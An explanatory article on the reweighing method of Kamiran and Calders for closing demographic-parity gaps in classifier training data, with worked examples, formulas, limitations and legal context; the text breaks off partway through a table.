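# Reweighing training data for demographic parity: the method of Kamiran and Calders

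## What the method is meant to fix

Reweighing prepares training data so that a machine-learning program trained on it selects people from two groups, such as men and women, at more equal rates. It gives each record a weight without changing the record itself, and records with larger weights count for more in training. Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy introduced the method in a 2009 workshop paper, *Building classifiers with independency constraints*. Kamiran and Calders gave it its standard form in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, published online in December 2011 and in print in 2012.

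The programs in question are classifiers, which sort cases into classes. Given a description of a loan applicant, for example, a classifier returns "grant" or "refuse". A learning algorithm works out the classifier's rule from a training set, a table of past cases in which each row describes one case and has a label giving the outcome. To find out how well the classifier does on new cases, developers keep some labelled rows out of training as a test set, have the classifier predict their labels, and compare its predictions with the actual labels. The share of correct predictions is the classifier's accuracy.

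Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy point out in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (2013) that most learning algorithms maximise only accuracy. If past decisions favoured men, a classifier that copies them well will favour men too. Testing won't reveal this bias, because the test labels come from the same decisions. Calders and his colleagues wanted a classifier that stays as accurate as possible while making favourable predictions at the same rate for both groups.

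### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the problem with ten invented job applicants, and the same ten will serve as the running example here.

| No. | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | Native | High school | Board | Yes |
| 2 | M | Native | University | Board | Yes |
| 3 | M | Native | High school | Board | Yes |
| 4 | M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Yes |
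| 5 | M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | No |
| 6 | F | Non-native | University | Education | No |
| 7 | F | Native | High school | Education | No |
| 8 | F | Native | None | Healthcare | Yes |
| 9 | F | Non-native | University | Education | No |
| 10 | F | Native | High school | Board | Yes |

The sensitive attribute, S, is the characteristic that decisions should not depend on, here sex. The favourable label, Y = 1, is the outcome people want, here a job. A group's base rate is the share of its records that carry the favourable label. It is 80% for men (4 of 5) and 40% for women (2 of 5). The rate for all ten applicants is 60%.

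The parity gap is the men's rate minus the women's, which is 40 percentage points in this table. Kamiran and Calders call this quantity "discrimination". They use a difference because someone who suspected bias in hiring would test whether the two hiring rates differ, and that statistical test is based on the difference between the rates. They grant that similar arguments support a ratio, by which measure the women's rate is half the men's. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on experimental design, defines the gap as an absolute difference, whereas Kamiran and Calders keep the sign, so a classifier that selects women at a higher rate than men has a negative gap.

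The same subtraction works for predictions, written Ŷ. A classifier satisfies demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, when it predicts the favourable label at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = woman)

A simple rule that rejects everyone who applies for a job in education and hires everyone else is right about nine of the ten applicants. Its one mistake is to hire applicant 5. It selects all five men and two of the five women, so the parity gap of its predictions is 60 points. This is larger than the gap in the data, although the rule does not use anyone's sex.

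Demographic parity does not take into account who deserved the job. The true and false positive rates do, provided the labels can be trusted. The true positive rate is the share of truly favourable cases that a classifier predicts to be favourable, and the false positive rate is the share of truly unfavourable cases that it predicts to be favourable. The education rule has a true positive rate of 100% for both men (4 of 4) and women (2 of 2). Its false positive rate is 100% for men, since it selects the one man the employers turned down, and 0% for women, since it selects none of the three women they turned down. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that both rates should be the same in every group, a condition they named equalized odds. The education rule does not meet this condition because its false positive rates differ between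 men and women.

Equalized odds and demographic parity are different targets. A classifier that reproduced all ten labels exactly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds, and it would still leave a parity gap of 40 points. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work through a larger invented case. A bank screens 6,000 experienced and 2,000 young workers for mortgages. A third of the experienced workers repay on time, and a tenth of the young ones do. Suppose the classifier has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups. Then it selects about 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young. The link between the quantities is

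selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If both error rates are equal across the groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

parity gap = (difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the bank, the gap is 23.3 points × 0.4, or about 9.3 points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier is useless, meaning it is as likely to select someone who will default as someone who will repay. When base rates differ, a useful classifier therefore cannot satisfy both conditions.

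Reweighing aims at demographic parity. One practical advantage is that measuring it requires only the predictions and group memberships, not a reliable record of which applicants were actually good. Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted demographic parity. They cite the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights as an example.

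The parity gap also does not adjust for other differences between the groups, as the ten applicants show. For board jobs, employers hired all three men and the only woman who applied. For healthcare jobs, they hired one of two men and the only woman. The other three women applied for jobs in education, where no men applied and nobody was hired. Within each job type, no woman did worse than the men, and the whole 40-point gap comes from the jobs people applied for. Whether the gap is justified depends on why the women applied where they did and why education hired nobody, and ten rows are too few to show either. Kamiran and colleagues state that they treat only the case in which no other attribute can justify the difference.

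### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Deleting the column for sex before training is an obvious remedy, but it fails when other columns carry the same information. Hardt and his co-authors call this remedy "fairness through unawareness", and Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, describes it as still the dominant paradigm. In the table of applicants, job type partly indicates sex, which is how the education rule could produce a gap of 60 points without using the sex column. The same problem occurs in real data such as the German credit dataset, a standard collection of loan applicants in which credit ratings correlate with age. Kamiran and colleagues report that deleting age does not remove the correlation, because home ownership, among other things, is a good predictor of age.

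They compare this with redlining, in which banks drew red lines on maps around districts where they would not lend. The banks did not need to know a person's race if they knew the address. Researchers now call it the redlining effect when a classifier disadvantages a group through attributes that correlate with the sensitive one.

Kamiran and Calders measured the effect on four datasets. On each, they trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a sequence of tests to a case, once with the sensitive attribute in the data and once without it. They made no other changes to the training data.

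| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | What the tree predicts | Parity gap with S (%) | Parity gap without S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Age | Credit rating | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Census Income | Sex | Income above $50,000 | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and Crimes | Share of Black residents | Major or minor violent crime | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | Sex | High-level occupation | 34.91 | 17.92 |

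Deletion barely changed the gap on three of the four datasets. The gap fell by about two points for German credit and for Communities and Crimes, and rose by a fraction of a point for Census Income. One likely reason for the rise is that the census records include a family relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife", which still reveal the sex of many married people. On the Dutch census, deleting sex cut the gap almost in half, but the remaining gap of nearly 18 points is still large. How much deletion achieves depends on how well the remaining columns predict the deleted one, which a developer will not usually know in advance.

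As a baseline in their experiments, Kamiran and Calders also delete the columns that correlate with the sensitive attribute. The gap between groups shrinks as they remove more of these columns, but accuracy falls too, because the columns also hold legitimate information. Deletion may not satisfy the law either. Kamiran and Calders cite the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which also covers unfavourable treatment based on a characteristic that generally belongs to people of one sex.

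Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, had already given the redlining problem a precise formulation, with the aim of finding discriminatory rules. Kamiran and Calders took up the next question, how to train a classifier on data known to be biased, and offered a first answer at a conference in Karachi in February 2009. Their paper, *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), proposed changing some of the labels in the training data, a technique they named massaging. That December, at a workshop in Miami, they and Pechenizkiy presented a less intrusive alternative, which leaves the labels alone and weights the records. The six-page workshop paper uses neutral language. It describes "unjustified dependencies" between an attribute and the label, and its goal is an accurate model whose predictions are independent of that attribute. The 33-page journal article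 grew out of these papers and one other from 2009. It presents massaging, reweighing and resampling together, and adds a theory of how much accuracy must be given up for a smaller gap.

### Three situations, three assumptions

The journal article describes three situations in which someone might want such a classifier. They differ in what is wrong with the data, which affects what a parity gap of zero would mean.

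One problem the method is meant to fix is bias in the past decisions used as training data. For example, an employment bureau wants to automate part of its matching using years of records on which candidates companies hired. For higher board positions, the companies systematically favoured white men. The labels therefore reflect both the companies' interest in a candidate's profile and their preference for a sex and a race, but the bureau wants to learn only the former.

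Bias can also come from how data are collected, without any prejudice. Researchers survey patients in several hospitals, each researcher covering one region, and the questionnaire contains vague items such as whether the patient is anxious. If the researcher around Eindhoven is quick to answer yes, a classifier will learn that people in Eindhoven suffer more from anxiety. Here the "sensitive attribute" is the source of the data. Requiring equal rates across sources assumes that the differences come more from the researchers than from the patients. That assumption could be false, and the data alone are not enough to check it.

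The remaining situation is the most awkward because the labels are correct. A borrower who can count on family help after losing a job is a lower risk to a bank, but the bank has no record of whether that help is available. If such help is more common in some ethnic groups than in others, ethnicity becomes a useful proxy, and a bank that used it would predict defaults more accurately and earn more. It would also break the law, because it would refuse individuals on the basis of a group average. Kamiran and Calders point to a similar conflict in car insurance. Male drivers have more accidents, but the European Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less than men. In cases like these, parity imposes a legal or moral constraint that makes predictions less accurate, rather than correcting an error in the records.

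To make the problem solvable by an algorithm, Kamiran and Calders consider only one sensitive attribute and one label, each with two values. They also make three assumptions, which they describe as strong.

Kamiran and Calders assume that the goal is the most accurate classifier among those with a parity gap of zero. This is sensible for the bank, but they concede that it is debatable for the employment bureau, because a classifier loses accuracy when it accepts a woman whom a company wrongly rejected. They argue that any other measure requires a guess about which records have wrong labels, and would favour algorithms based on the same guess. This seems a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair, but when labels are biased, some of the accuracy a method appears to lose may not be a real loss.

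Kamiran and Calders also assume that the learning algorithm may use S, each applicant's sex, during training, but that the finished classifier should not use it to make predictions. A classifier with access to S could close the gap by applying a higher standard to men than to women, and an organisation might then have to answer in court for "reverse discrimination". They add that it would be contradictory to use an attribute to ensure that decisions do not depend on it. The drawback of the restriction is that the classifier has less information to work with.

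Finally, they assume that the overall rate of favourable predictions should stay close to the rate in the training data. A bank has only so much money to lend and a university only so many places, so neither can reach parity by accepting everybody. For the ten applicants this fixes the target exactly. The employers hired six people, so a classifier that meets all the conditions must select three men and three women. Even one that could reproduce every label would have to turn down one man whom the employers hired and accept one woman whom they rejected, and its accuracy would drop from 100% to 80%. Kamiran and Calders prove that for such a perfect classifier the smallest possible loss of accuracy is always

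2 × (share of men) × (share of women) × (reduction in the parity gap)

which for the ten applicants is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

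## Choosing the inputs and computing the weights

To use reweighing, a developer chooses a label, a sensitive attribute and the records to train on, then calculates the weights from them. Kamiran and Calders call the method parameter-free because it has no settings to tune. The developer therefore has to make any judgement about what fairness requires when choosing the label, attribute and records.

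### Labels, groups and records

The developer first decides which value of the label is favourable. This is easy for jobs and loans but less so in medicine, where the positive label may be an illness. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) discusses predictions of postpartum depression, where a positive prediction benefits a patient who is ill because it can lead to care. The choice of favourable label determines only the sign of the parity gap. It doesn't affect the weights, because the formula treats both labels the same way.

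The choice of label column matters much more. Medical datasets rarely record a patient's true condition, so developers rely on substitutes such as diagnosis codes, treatment records or spending. Ionescu and colleagues warn that these also reflect who had access to care. Suppose clinics screen mothers from a minority less often and therefore miss many cases of depression. The minority's recorded rate may then be too low, and if it is below the average, reweighing will give the minority's recorded cases more weight. If the clinics instead record every case and the minority has an above-average rate, reweighing will give those cases less weight. The developer can't tell from the recorded counts which situation applies.

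The user also has to define the groups. Kamiran and Calders work with two groups and two labels, so they had to simplify some of their data. In the Communities and Crimes dataset, they split American communities into two groups using a threshold of 0.06 on the figure for Black residents, and they divided the number of violent crimes into "major" and "minor". A different threshold would change the groups and probably the gap between them. When an attribute has many values, they suggest keeping the disadvantaged group separate and merging all the others.

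Merging groups before reweighing can lower the weighted hiring rate of a group that is already below average. Suppose a firm receives 100 applications from each of three ethnic groups and hires 70% of group A, 30% of group B and 20% of group C. A developer who is worried about C merges A and B, whose joint rate is 50%. Reweighing then brings both the merged group and C to the overall rate of 40%. But within the merged group, every hired applicant gets a weight of 0.8 and every rejected applicant a weight of 1.2, so B's weighted rate drops from 30% to about 22%, far below C's 40%, while A's is still about 61%. Merging is unnecessary because the formula works for any number of groups.

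The developer does not have to say which group is disadvantaged, and a wrong guess does not change the weights. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Iyer (2021), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Limited Demographically Labeled Data*, used a dataset of bank clients in which the favourable label means signing up for a deposit. Although they call clients over 25 the privileged group, only 12% of these clients have the favourable label, compared with 23% of the younger ones. Reweighing therefore roughly halves the weight of the younger clients' favourable records.

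The weights should be computed from the training records alone. Kamiran and Calders tested their classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Each time, they applied their methods to the nine training parts and left the test part unaltered. A weighted test set would represent an imaginary population in which the groups have equal base rates, whereas the developer wants to know how the classifier will do with real applicants. If test labels were used to compute the weights, the test would also no longer be independent of the training. Weights computed from the whole dataset would not balance the training part exactly, because its cells have slightly different proportions.

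### From counts to weights

Let n be the number of training records, n_s the number in group s, n_y the number with label y, and n_sy the number with both. All records that share one group and one label form a cell, so n_sy is the size of a cell. Every record in the cell gets the same weight:

W(s, y) = (n_s × n_y) / (n × n_sy)

If the group and the label were independent, the expected size of the cell would be n_s × n_y / n. The weight is this expected size divided by the actual size, so cells with fewer records than expected get weights above 1 and those with more get weights below 1.

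Written with shares instead of counts, the weight is P(s)P(y) / P(s, y). Since P(s, y) equals P(s) × P(y | s), where P(y | s) is the share of group s that has label y, the group's size cancels:

W(s, y) = P(y) / P(y | s)

The weight of a record with a favourable label is the overall rate of favourable labels divided by the rate of favourable labels in that record's group.

Group size still matters indirectly, because the overall rate is closer to the base rate of the larger group. The smaller group therefore gets weights further from 1. Ionescu and colleagues simulated populations in which about 13.5% of group A and 10% of group B have a medical event. If A makes up a fifth of the population, the overall rate is 10.7%, so cases in A get a weight of about 0.79 and cases in B a weight of 1.07. If the groups are equally large, the overall rate is 11.75%, and the weights are about 0.87 and 1.18.

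Under the formula, a group's favourable records gain or lose weight depending on whether its base rate is below or above the average, not on how well the group is represented. The young bank clients are a minority, but their favourable records lose weight because their base rate is above the average. A common description of the method is therefore too loose. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes the higher weights as going to favourable records from underrepresented groups and to unfavourable records from overrepresented groups.

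It takes only a few lines to prove that the weights make group and label independent. Multiplying the size of a cell by its weight gives the cell's weighted count:

n_sy × (n_s × n_y) / (n × n_sy) = n_s × n_y / n

The actual size of the cell has dropped out. The other properties follow by addition:

- The label totals n_y add up to n, so the weighted size of group s is n_s × n / n = n_s. Every group keeps its size.
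- The group sizes n_s also add up to n, so the weighted total of label y is n_y. Every label keeps its total.
- The sum of all the weights is n, so the average weight is 1.
- The weighted rate of favourable labels in group s is (n_s × n_1 / n) / n_s = n_1 / n, where n_1 is the number of favourable labels. This is the overall rate, and it is the same in every group.

The weighted share of each cell is therefore P(s) × P(y), which makes group and label independent in the weighted data. This holds for any number of groups and labels, as long as no cell is empty.

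### The ten applicants with their weights

In the table of ten applicants, half are women and 60% got a job. If hiring were independent of sex, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants, or three people, would be hired women. The employers hired two women, so each of them gets a weight of 3 / 2 = 1.5. The weights for the other cells are calculated in the same way.

| Cell | Applicants | Actual size | Expected size | Weight |
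|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 8, 10 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Women rejected | 6, 7, 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Men hired | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Men rejected | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After weighting, the hired women count as 2 × 1.5 = 3 people and the rejected women as 3 × 0.67 ≈ 2, so the women's hiring rate is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The hired men count as 4 × 0.75 = 3 and the rejected man as 2, so the men's rate is also 60%. The parity gap in the training data has fallen from 40 percentage points to zero. Each group still counts as five people, and the total number of hires is still six.

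Other weights would also close the gap. A developer could keep the men's weights at 1 and give each hired woman a weight of 2 and each rejected woman a weight of one third, raising the women's rate to the men's 80%. But the overall rate would then also be 80%, and the method is meant to keep it at 60%. If the group sizes and label totals must stay the same, independence determines the weighted count of every cell, so the formula gives the only possible set of cell weights.

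One sentence in the 2012 article gets the direction of the weighting wrong. Kamiran and Calders write that, to compensate for the bias, they will assign "lower weights to objects that have been deprived or favored". But their own formula, printed directly below, raises the weight of hired women to 1.5, and earlier in the same section they correctly state that favourable records of the disadvantaged group get higher weights than its unfavourable ones. The sentence is evidently a slip, but it could lead to a serious mistake. If a programmer divided the actual size by the expected size, instead of the reverse, the weighted rate would be about 91% for men and 23% for women, and the gap would grow from 40 points to 69. A programmer can easily guard against this by computing each group's weighted rate before training and checking that the rates are equal.

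### Small cells and lost information

Saini and colleagues give another example with ten records, adapted from data on a fire department's promotion exam. Five of the seven white candidates and one of the three Hispanic candidates were promoted. The weights are 0.84 for each promoted white candidate, 1.4 for each white candidate who was not promoted, 1.8 for the promoted Hispanic candidate and 0.6 for each of the other two Hispanic candidates. Both groups again have a weighted promotion rate of 60%.

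Only one of the three Hispanic candidates here was promoted, and that person has the lowest combined exam score, 78.4 compared with 79.7 and 80.9. In training, this record counts three times as much as either of the others. A learning algorithm could therefore associate lower scores with promotion among Hispanic candidates. The weights are correct, but they magnify anything unusual about the few people in a small cell.

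The problem can be much worse. Suppose 60% of 1,000 records have the favourable label, but only one person in a group of 100 does. If group and label were independent, we would expect 60 favourable records in the group, so that one person gets a weight of 60. If a second member of the group had also received the favourable label, the weight would have been about 30, so a single decision can change the weight too much for it to be a reliable basis for training.

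If a cell is empty, the formula divides by zero. For example, if a company has never hired a woman, reweighing its records cannot give the algorithm any examples of hired women to learn from. The developer then has to find more data, merge groups, or change some labels, as in the massaging technique of 2009.

Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they weight respondents, and they measure the loss with the effective sample size, a formula they usually credit to Leslie Kish:

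effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the actual number of records if all the weights are equal, and it falls as the weights vary more. For the ten applicants, the weights add up to 10 and their squares add up to 2 × 2.25 + 3 × 0.44 + 4 × 0.5625 + 1 × 4, or about 12.08. The effective sample size is therefore 10² / 12.08, or about 8.3, which means the weighted table contains roughly as much information as 8.3 equally weighted records. The formula applies to the estimate of an average under certain assumptions, and it is only a rough guide for a classifier.

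The effective sample size is worth computing for each group as well as for the whole dataset. The Census Income data that Kamiran and Calders used had 32,650 men, about 30% of whom earned more than $50,000, and 16,192 women, about 11% of whom did. The weights range from about 0.8 for high-earning men to 2.2 for high-earning women. The effective sample size is about 93% of the actual size for the whole dataset and about 85% for the women. The loss hardly matters with cells this large, but for the group of 100 people with one favourable record, the effective sample size is less than 3.

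A developer can cap extreme weights to make training more stable, but this brings back part of the gap. If the cap for the ten applicants were 1.5, the weight of the rejected man would fall from 2 to 1.5, and the men's weighted rate would rise to 3 / 4.5, or about 67%. The gap in the training data would then be almost 7 percentage points. It seems best to report the cap as a compromise between stability and balance.

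### Several sensitive attributes

Laws against discrimination usually cover several characteristics, but Kamiran and Calders handle only one at a time. An obvious extension is to combine several into one composite sensitive attribute and apply the weight formula unchanged. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) combines attributes such as sex and race in this way, with values that include "Black female", for the related problem of choosing the best k candidates from a list.

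The drawback is that the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of attributes. Saini and colleagues give the count as 2^(n+1) for n attributes with two values each, so one attribute makes 4 cells, two make 8, three make 16, and ten make 2,048. The number grows even faster when attributes have more than two values.

The ten applicants are too few even for two attributes. Sex, ethnicity and the hiring decision together make eight cells, and the method cannot compute weights for two of them because they are empty. The employers hired all three native men and rejected both non-native women, so there are no rejected native men or hired non-native women.

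Real datasets have the same shortage. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examines predictions of death among hospital patients, who fall into 30 subgroups by ethnicity, gender and type of insurance. The subgroups contain between 9 and 817 patients (median 45.5) and between 1 and 101 deaths (median 5). The study is about how well predictions work for each subgroup, not about reweighing, but many weights computed from such counts would be based on only a handful of deaths. The researchers restricted their main comparison to subgroups with at least 100 patients and five deaths. A similar minimum would be sensible for weights, although a subgroup that met it could still have only five records in a cell.

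Balancing sex and ethnicity separately helps avoid small cells, but it can leave the subgroups formed by combining them unbalanced. In an invented example, a firm receives 100 applications from each of four subgroups.

| Subgroup | Hired | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native men | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Non-native men | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Native women | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Non-native women | 80 | 20 | 80% |

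The firm hires 60% of the men, the women, the native applicants and the non-native applicants. Sex and ethnicity are each independent of the label, so reweighing for either one leaves every record with a weight of 1. But non-native men and native women are hired at half the rate of the other applicants. Reweighing for the composite attribute accounts for this difference by giving a weight of 1.5 to each hired applicant from these two subgroups and 0.75 to each hired applicant from the others.

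Balancing one attribute can also hide large differences that were already in the data. When the ten applicants are weighted for sex, the weighted rate is 60% for women overall, but about 82% for native women and zero for non-native women. *Beyond Demographic Balance* reports that in the hospital data, results for one attribute at a time can hide substantial differences between combinations of attributes, and not only in very small subgroups. The true positive rate ranged from 33% to 100% across the 30 combinations, though the extremes are partly due to some combinations having few patients.

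The developer therefore has to choose between fine groups with unstable weights and coarse groups that may hide a disadvantage. A reasonable approach is to start with all the combinations, check the size of each cell, and merge only subgroups that are too small and have similar base rates. The example of groups A, B and C shows what happens when the base rates of merged groups are far apart. But the base rates of small subgroups are themselves uncertain, so applying this rule also requires some knowledge of the setting.

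Some attributes are numbers, such as age or the share of residents who belong to an ethnic group, and cutting them into groups loses information. *FairReweighing* (2025) replaces the cell counts with estimates of how densely the records cluster around each value, so it can handle several numerical attributes at once. The researchers tested it on the Communities and Crimes data, using the shares of Black, white and Asian residents. In one version, their measure of unfairness fell from 0.201 to 0.022 for the Black share and from 0.274 to 0.022 for the white share, while it stayed at 0.002 for the Asian share. The model's predictions also got worse, and the proportion of variation they explained fell from 0.635 to 0.493. The method aimed to make predictions independent of the attribute among cases with the same true outcome, which is closer to equalized odds than to demographic parity, so these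 figures do not show how well it would close a parity gap.

### When few records show the group

The formula requires the group of every training record, and many organisations never collected it. They may still have it for a small part of the data, for example because they asked some people to test the classifier. In 2021, Ozdayi and colleagues trained a model to predict the sensitive attribute from the other columns, using only the records in which it was known. They then filled in the missing values with the model's predictions and computed the usual weights.

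They tested the remedy on the Adult dataset, also called Census Income, using logistic regression, a standard classifier that turns a weighted sum of the attributes into a probability. They left the sex column out of the classifier's inputs. Without treatment, its predictions had a parity gap of 30.3 points on the test data. The table gives the gap after reweighing, averaged over ten runs.

| Share of training records with known sex | Parity gap (points) |
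|---|---|
| 100% | 19.9 |
| 10% | 17.8 |
| 1% | 20.9 |
| 0.5% | 22.1 |
| 0.25% | 26.6 |
| 0.1% | 25.4 |

With sex labelled in 1% of the records, the remedy achieved about nine tenths of the reduction it achieved with full information. With 0.1%, or about 20 people, it achieved almost half. The average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate stayed at about 82% throughout. Reweighing left a considerable gap even when everyone's sex was known, so missing labels were not the main obstacle.

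The gap was smaller with 10% of the labels than with all of them. The same happened in the bank data, where the gap was 13.0 points instead of 18.7. Ozdayi and colleagues suggest that noise in the group labels may help the classifier generalise. They did not test this, and adding errors on purpose would be unwise. They also found that their own method, which learns the weights during training, did better on the Adult data when labels were very scarce, with a gap of 22.3 points with 0.1% of them.

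These results probably overstate how well the remedy works. Ozdayi and colleagues point out that it works only if the other columns predict the sensitive attribute. The Adult data suit it well because they include a family relationship column, but in other datasets the predictions will be worse. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 men with a base rate of 80% and 1,000 women with a base rate of 40%, and the model gets the sex of one person in ten wrong, regardless of the label. The predicted women then have a base rate of 44% and the predicted men one of 76%, so the weights are too mild, and some people get weights meant for the other sex. After weighting, the real women have a rate of about 52% and the real men one of about 68%. The gap in the training data is still more than 16 points, although the developer's check on the predicted groups would show a gap of zero.

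The check therefore has to use records with known group membership, preferably a random sample. People who volunteer their ethnicity may differ from those who do not, and a model trained only on volunteers may make more mistakes about everyone else. Giving a weight of 1 to every record with an unknown group avoids wrong guesses, but when only 1% of the records have a known group, it leaves the training data almost unchanged.

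### What the law allows

An organisation that has the data may still not be allowed to use it. European data protection law specially protects certain categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, so reweighing by ethnicity needs a specific exception. Reweighing by sex or age needs only the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data, because neither is in a specially protected category.

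The EU's AI Act contains such an exception, and a recent amendment widened it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The old exception covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them. The new one also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. For these added groups, the exception applies only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article permits but does not require them to correct such bias.

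In every case the use of the data must be "strictly necessary". Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the European Commission had proposed a simple necessity test and that the legislators restored the stricter one. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
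- Technical measures limit the re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

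Reweighing fits these conditions fairly well because it uses the attribute only before and during training. But whenever the base rates differ, a record's weight and label together reveal its group. Anyone who knows the formula can tell that a hired applicant with a weight of 1.5 is a woman and one with a weight of 0.75 is a man. A developer who deletes the ethnicity column but keeps the labels and weights has in effect kept it, so it would be prudent to delete the weights as well. Article 4a covers only data processing. Whether it is lawful to treat records differently because of ethnicity is a separate question under anti-discrimination law.

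In the United States the rules depend on the sector. Kamiran and Calders cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The regulation that implements it, as Ozdayi and colleagues quoted it in 2021, also generally bars creditors from requesting or collecting information about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The exceptions generally concern tests of compliance with fair lending rules. Under that wording, a lender might have the data to measure a parity gap but no clear permission to use that data in training.

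Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. A classifier trained with weights applies the same rule to every applicant, which counts in its favour, but race or sex helped to shape that rule. The firefighters' data come from a dispute about a similar issue. New Haven threw out the results of its promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored high enough, and in 2009, in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled against the city. It held that an employer may take such a step only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends to reweighing, which changes a rule before anyone applies, whereas New Haven discarded results that candidates had already earned.

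## Training with the weights or resampling the data

A developer can use the weights in two ways. Many learning algorithms accept a weight for each record, which sets how much that record counts in training. For algorithms that do not, Kamiran and Calders build a new training set in which some records appear more than once and others not at all. Both methods balance the cells in the same way, but they treat individual records differently, and with some classifiers only one of them has any effect.

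### Weights inside the learning algorithm

Logistic regression learns by reducing a loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability p of being hired moves away from the actual label. The penalty is −ln(p) for a hired applicant and −ln(1 − p) for a rejected one. Weighted training multiplies each penalty by the record's weight and minimises the sum.

The algorithm starts from a rough guess and improves it in small steps. In each step, every record pulls the overall hiring probability up or down in proportion to weight × (label − p), where the label is 1 for hired and 0 for rejected, and p is the applicant's current predicted probability of being hired. Suppose p starts at 50% for all ten applicants. Without weights, the men's pulls add up to 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the women's to 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. With the weights, both sums are 0.5, so the first step gives no reason to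 treat men and women differently.

Other algorithms learn by counting, so each record adds its weight to the count instead of 1. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, starts with the overall odds of being hired and multiplies them by one ratio for each attribute. The ratio for women is their share of the hired applicants divided by their share of the rejected ones. In the unweighted table this is 2/6 divided by 3/4, or 0.44, so being a woman more than halves the odds. In the weighted table it is 3/6 divided by 2/4, or 1, so the sex attribute no longer changes the odds. The weights also change other ratios. The ratio for healthcare jobs falls from 1.33 to 0.75 because the only rejected healthcare applicant, applicant 5, has the largest weight.

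A decision tree algorithm chooses the test that best separates hired from rejected applicants, usually measured by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the label. Testing for sex first would gain 0.12 bits in the unweighted table and nothing in the weighted one, where both hiring rates are 60%. At the end of each branch, the tree predicts the label with the larger total weight. Two of the three healthcare applicants were hired, and although they have only 53% of the healthcare weight, that is still enough for the tree to predict "hired".

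The balance holds only for the table as a whole. Within healthcare, the weighted hiring rate is 100% for women and 27% for men, so a tree trained with sex as an input could still split on it at a lower node.

Kamiran and Calders describe reweighing as a form of cost-sensitive learning, in which some mistakes cost more than others. In spam filtering, for example, losing a genuine e-mail is worse than letting an advertisement through. With the weights for the ten applicants, rejecting a woman whom the employers hired costs 1.5, and accepting one whom they rejected costs 0.67. If a woman's probability of being hired is p, rejecting her has an expected cost of 1.5 × p and accepting her has an expected cost of 0.67 × (1 − p). Accepting her has the lower expected cost if p is above 0.67 / (0.67 + 1.5), or about 31%. For men, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 0.75), or about 73%.

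Kamiran and Calders withhold sex from the finished classifier because of these different thresholds. Without it, the algorithm must find a single rule that keeps the total penalty low for both groups. The penalties are also unusual because they depend only on the sizes of the cells, not on anyone's actual loss. If the employers had hired fewer men, the penalty for rejecting a woman would be lower.

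### Uniform sampling

The term "reweighing" changed meaning between the two papers. In the 2009 workshop paper, it meant drawing a new training set from the old one with probabilities proportional to the weights, and with replacement, so the same record could be drawn more than once. The 2012 article uses the term for passing the weights directly to the learning algorithm and treats sampling as a separate method, so the 2009 results for "Reweighing" are results for sampling.

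Drawing from the whole table makes the cell sizes random. If a developer draws ten applicants this way, each has a 30% chance of being a hired woman. The new table will contain three hired women on average, but about 3% of such tables will contain none. In their 2012 article, Kamiran and Calders avoid this by sampling within each cell until it has exactly the size that independence requires. They illustrate the method with 40 records, 20 from each group.

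| Cell | Actual size | Required size | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group, favourable label | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
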